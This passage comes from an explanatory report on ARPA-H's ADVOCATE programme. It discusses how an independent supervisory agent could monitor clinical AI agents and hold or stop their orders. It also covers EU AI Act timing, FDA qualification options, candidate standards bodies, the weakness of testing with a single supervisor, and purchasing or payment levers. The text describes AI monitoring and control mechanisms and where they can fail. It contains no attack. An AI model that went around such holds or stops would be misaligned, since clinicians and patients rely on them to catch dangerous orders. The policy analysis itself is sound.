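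The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these articles would not apply directly. If that proposal becomes law, the requirements would apply to clinical agents mainly through later device rules.

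Even in full force, the Act would not produce a common interface, because three manufacturers could each comply with a different log and a different stop button. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards for the Act, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A clinical protocol with that status would appeal to manufacturers, but the standards being written cover AI in general and are unlikely to specify what happens to a half-finished prescription when an agent is stopped.

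### Development tool or medical device?

ARPA-H requires ADVOCATE's supervisory agent to meet the criteria for qualification as a Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT). The agency expects this to let the software become the "industry standard tool" for monitoring generative and agentic AI. The FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* describes a voluntary programme for tools, such as biomarker tests, patient questionnaires and computer models, that companies can use to develop and evaluate devices. When the FDA qualifies a tool for a stated purpose, other companies can use it for that purpose without proving again that it works.

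Part of the supervisor's work fits this category well. Stanford's software could read 2,000 stored decisions by the furosemide agent and estimate how many contain a serious error. If the FDA qualified the software for that purpose, a manufacturer could use the estimate in an application, and the agency could compare results across manufacturers. The software would be a measuring instrument, and no patient's treatment that day would depend on its output.

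A gate is much harder to fit into the category. ARPA-H wants the same software to decide which actions may proceed and to prevent errors in real time. If it holds the order for 80 mg, the patient stays on 40 mg and may spend another night short of breath. US law defines a device largely by its maker's intent, and includes products intended to treat disease or lessen its effects. Software that can withhold a treatment appears to fall within that definition.

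The FDA regulates accessories, which it describes as devices intended to support, supplement or augment the performance of another device. A supervisor that filters a clinical agent's orders seems to fit that description, although a developer could argue that it treats nobody and only checks another device. The legal exemption for decision support is unlikely to apply, because it covers certain software whose basis a health professional can review independently, and nobody reviews a hold that takes effect automatically.

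The developer might instead split the product so that the supervisor only produces a risk score and the hospital's own software blocks any order that scores above a threshold. The hospital could then choose the threshold, and its policy would be visible. But if the software always follows the score, an error in the score still stops the patient's dose, and the FDA would have good reason to judge the combined system by that effect.

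The supervisor could probably be both a development tool, when it measures stored or shadow-mode decisions, and a device or part of one, when it holds live orders. The FDA does not appear to have decided this publicly. The distinction matters to hospitals because qualification as a development tool does not authorise a company to market a device. Medical devices also come with duties to control quality and report serious incidents.

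Qualification also suits ARPA-H's goal of a supervisor for any disease poorly, because the FDA qualifies a tool for a defined context of use. Results from heart failure would provide little evidence of how well the software spots a dangerous insulin dose, so Stanford might need a separate qualification for each disease area.

An industry-standard tool is different from a standard protocol. If every hospital bought the same qualified supervisor, its interface would become the standard in practice, whether or not anyone else could implement it, and every hospital would share its blind spots. To leave room for competitors, the FDA could qualify the tool while ARPA-H separately published the interface and invited others to build supervisors that use it.

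### Who might write it

No candidate combines clinical knowledge, speed and the power to enforce a standard. The entries below are judgements based on what each candidate has done so far.

| Candidate | Authority | Clinical knowledge | Speed | Openness | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVOCATE's teams | Their own contracts | Strong in heart failure | Months | Open protocol; private development so far | ARPA-H can drop a team |
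| HL7 | Established health data standards body | Strong | One to several years | Public drafts and ballots | Only if governments or buyers adopt its work |
| IHE | Profiles that hospitals and vendors already use | Strong on workflow | One to several years | Public profiles and test events | Buyers can demand test results |
| IEEE and ISO/IEC committees | International recognition | Strong on devices, weaker on agents | Several years or more | Formal votes; many texts cost money | Regulators can recognise their standards |
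| NIST and agent-standards groups | National guidance or industry agreement | Little | Months to years | Mostly public | Almost none in healthcare |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Hospital accreditation and industry guidance | Strong on hospital practice | Months to a year or two | Consultation, with private final decisions | Strong over hospitals, weak over manufacturers |
| ECRI | Safety advice and an FDA contract | Strong on device failures | Unclear | Seeks hospital partners | Influence on purchasing |
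| Record-system vendors | Their own products | Strong on ordering | Months | Usually limited | Can refuse access to records and orders |

ADVOCATE's teams have the best reason to start, since their agents have to connect in 2027. ARPA-H announced in September that the teams would help establish shared requirements for interoperability and standards for evaluation. They will also learn what happens when a hold arrives late in a real record system, which a committee would have to imagine. However, they will have no role after the programme ends unless somebody adopts their work.

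HL7 is probably the best organization to publish the standard. Its progress on the AI transparency guide suggests that it can work at a useful speed when it is mostly labeling existing data. Standardizing commands would probably take longer, since HL7 and IHE have deferred control functions for bedside devices. IHE's experience with test events would help more than another document, because engineers at these events discover when two products implement the same sentence differently.

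The IEEE and ISO/IEC committees would give a standard the broadest international recognition, but they work slowly. The unfinished IEEE standard for external control of bedside devices will come too late to shape ADVOCATE's first prototypes. The committees could still supply rules for dividing safety work between the makers of two connected products.

General agent standards are moving faster. NIST, the US standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that covers interoperability, security and agent identity. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit for shared software projects, now hosts both MCP and A2A. These groups can settle how a supervisor proves its identity, but they have no particular expertise in clinical questions such as whether a diuretic order should be cancelled if the supervisor doesn't respond.

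The Joint Commission, which accredits most large US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health system group, published joint guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025. The guidance covers monitoring quality after deployment and reporting safety events. They planned to follow it with practical playbooks and a voluntary certification. The Joint Commission would be an unusual choice to write the message specifications, but it could eventually ask a hospital to demonstrate that it can stop an agent, and the hospital would then press its suppliers for a working interface.

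ECRI's work could show which messages matter. Its chief executive said in November that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. He also said its network for reporting device problems had begun to receive reports about AI. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals, according to Health Data Management. For instance, if the reports show that hospitals most often fail to identify which model version was running, a standard should deal with that first.

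Medical societies could supply the standard's clinical content. The American Heart Association supports ADVOCATE and has its own centre for evaluating cardiovascular AI, as BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) reports. The association's specialists could help decide how recent a potassium result must be for a dose increase to go ahead.

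Record vendors have the most immediate power. In a hospital that uses Epic's or Oracle's record system, an agent that cannot write to that system cannot place the furosemide order. If either vendor required every agent to pass through a gate before writing an order, manufacturers would comply quickly. But that vendor might also sell its own agents and could give them better access than competitors' agents. A vendor could connect 12 agents and three supervisors with 15 connections and no open standard, but hospitals would then depend on its terms.

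As of early December 2026, none of these organisations appears to have published a profile for supervising clinical agents. A sensible division of the work would be for ADVOCATE's teams to write the first version, HL7 and IHE to maintain and test it, and hospitals and the FDA to give manufacturers reasons to use it.

### The problem of a single supervisor

ADVOCATE will test the agent side of a protocol better than the supervisory side, because Stanford is its only supervisory team. Its three clinical agents differ enough to expose vague wording about what an agent must report, but only Stanford's product will send commands.

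Suppose Stanford's supervisor always holds one proposal at a time, and the only rule in the standard is that an agent "must obey a hold". All three clinical agents pass their tests. Later, another company's supervisor sends a hold for a whole patient because two people's records may have been mixed up. One agent stops all orders, another stops only the newest and the third rejects the message. The rule was always ambiguous, but the tests didn't reveal it because Stanford's supervisor only held single proposals.

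HL7's maturity scale requires successful tests among at least three independently developed systems before part of a FHIR specification reaches level 2. ADVOCATE has four such systems, so it could meet a similar rule even though only one of them sends holds. A better rule would require at least two independent products on each side.

A single supervisory team has advantages. Four teams can agree on a change in one meeting, and clinical agent teams do not have to adapt to competing designs while their own products are unfinished. As a university, Stanford also has less commercial reason than a device company to keep the interface private. For a first prototype, these advantages may outweigh the lack of variety.

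These arguments are less persuasive for a standard. If Stanford's software missed its targets, ARPA-H would have no other software to use in the patient trials, so it has a strong reason to work around problems in the design. Stanford could also settle an unclear rule by telephone, and the answer might never be added to the text of the standard.

ARPA-H could reduce the risk cheaply by paying an outside group to build a second, very simple supervisor from the published text alone. This supervisor could send holds, expired commands, duplicate commands and a stop, then check whether the three agents respond correctly. It would not need to judge treatment well. The Johns Hopkins laboratory that evaluates ADVOCATE would be a natural choice to build it. Any question its engineers had to ask Stanford would show where the text is incomplete.

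### From working code to a requirement

In the most orderly route, the teams would first publish their code, their tests and a description of every message. HL7 or IHE would turn the description into a profile for trial use, and other companies would implement it and try it out at test events. After revisions, a standards body would ask the FDA to recognise the profile. Manufacturers could then cite it in their applications, and European standards bodies could adapt it for the AI Act or later device rules.

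The FDA could define a standard sooner, when it decides on an individual product. A low- or moderate-risk device with no earlier equivalent can go through the agency's De Novo process. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can set special controls, which are requirements that also apply to later devices of the same type. The controls for the first heart failure agent could require a readable event stream and a tested external stop. If the FDA instead put the agent in its highest risk class, it would approve products one by one, and the conditions on one would not automatically apply to the next.

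ARPA-H designed ADVOCATE with such a precedent in mind. According to Fierce Healthcare, the agency deliberately chose a product that clearly falls under the FDA's authority, and it can reimburse the FDA for work that speeds up the process. But a special control would probably describe a capability and leave the format open, so the manufacturer of the second agent could meet it with a different protocol unless the FDA named one.

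Certification of record systems is another precedent. In 2020, the US health department required vendors to offer FHIR Release 4 interfaces by the end of 2022 to keep their products certified. This made FHIR available in most American hospitals within about four years of Release 4 coming out. A similar rule could require record systems to let hospitals block an agent's orders and verify a supervisor's approval. Such a rule looks unlikely soon, because the department proposed in December 2025 to cut its certification requirements by about half. AdvaMed also wants the FDA to remain the only federal regulator of AI-enabled devices, so manufacturers might oppose regulating their agents through record-system certification.

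Hospital purchasing could establish a standard faster than regulation. A hospital's contract can require an agent to pass a published conformance test before it is allowed to write orders. Kaiser and the health systems in Duke's team will have run such agents by 2029, and other buyers could use their contracts as templates. Small hospitals have less bargaining power, but they could copy the clause or buy through a group. The Joint Commission could reinforce the requirement by asking hospitals for the results of a stop drill.

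Payment could have a similar effect. ARPA-H wants the patient trials to produce evidence on cost and safety for insurers, including Medicare, the federal programme that covers most older Americans. Medicare could in principle pay for an agent only if an independent supervisor can monitor it. Many heart failure patients are over 65, so few manufacturers could ignore this requirement.

The timing makes it easier to start with a purchasing requirement than with FDA recognition. If the prototypes connect in March 2027, HL7 could ballot a trial-use profile in 2028. ADVOCATE's clinical agent teams must submit their FDA applications by about September 2028, and the patient trials should end around December 2029. If HL7 holds the profile until those results are in, the FDA is unlikely to recognise it before 2030. The agency will therefore probably have to decide on the first agent before it has a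 finished standard to cite. Duke and Kaiser can write the draft profile into their contracts as soon as its tests work.
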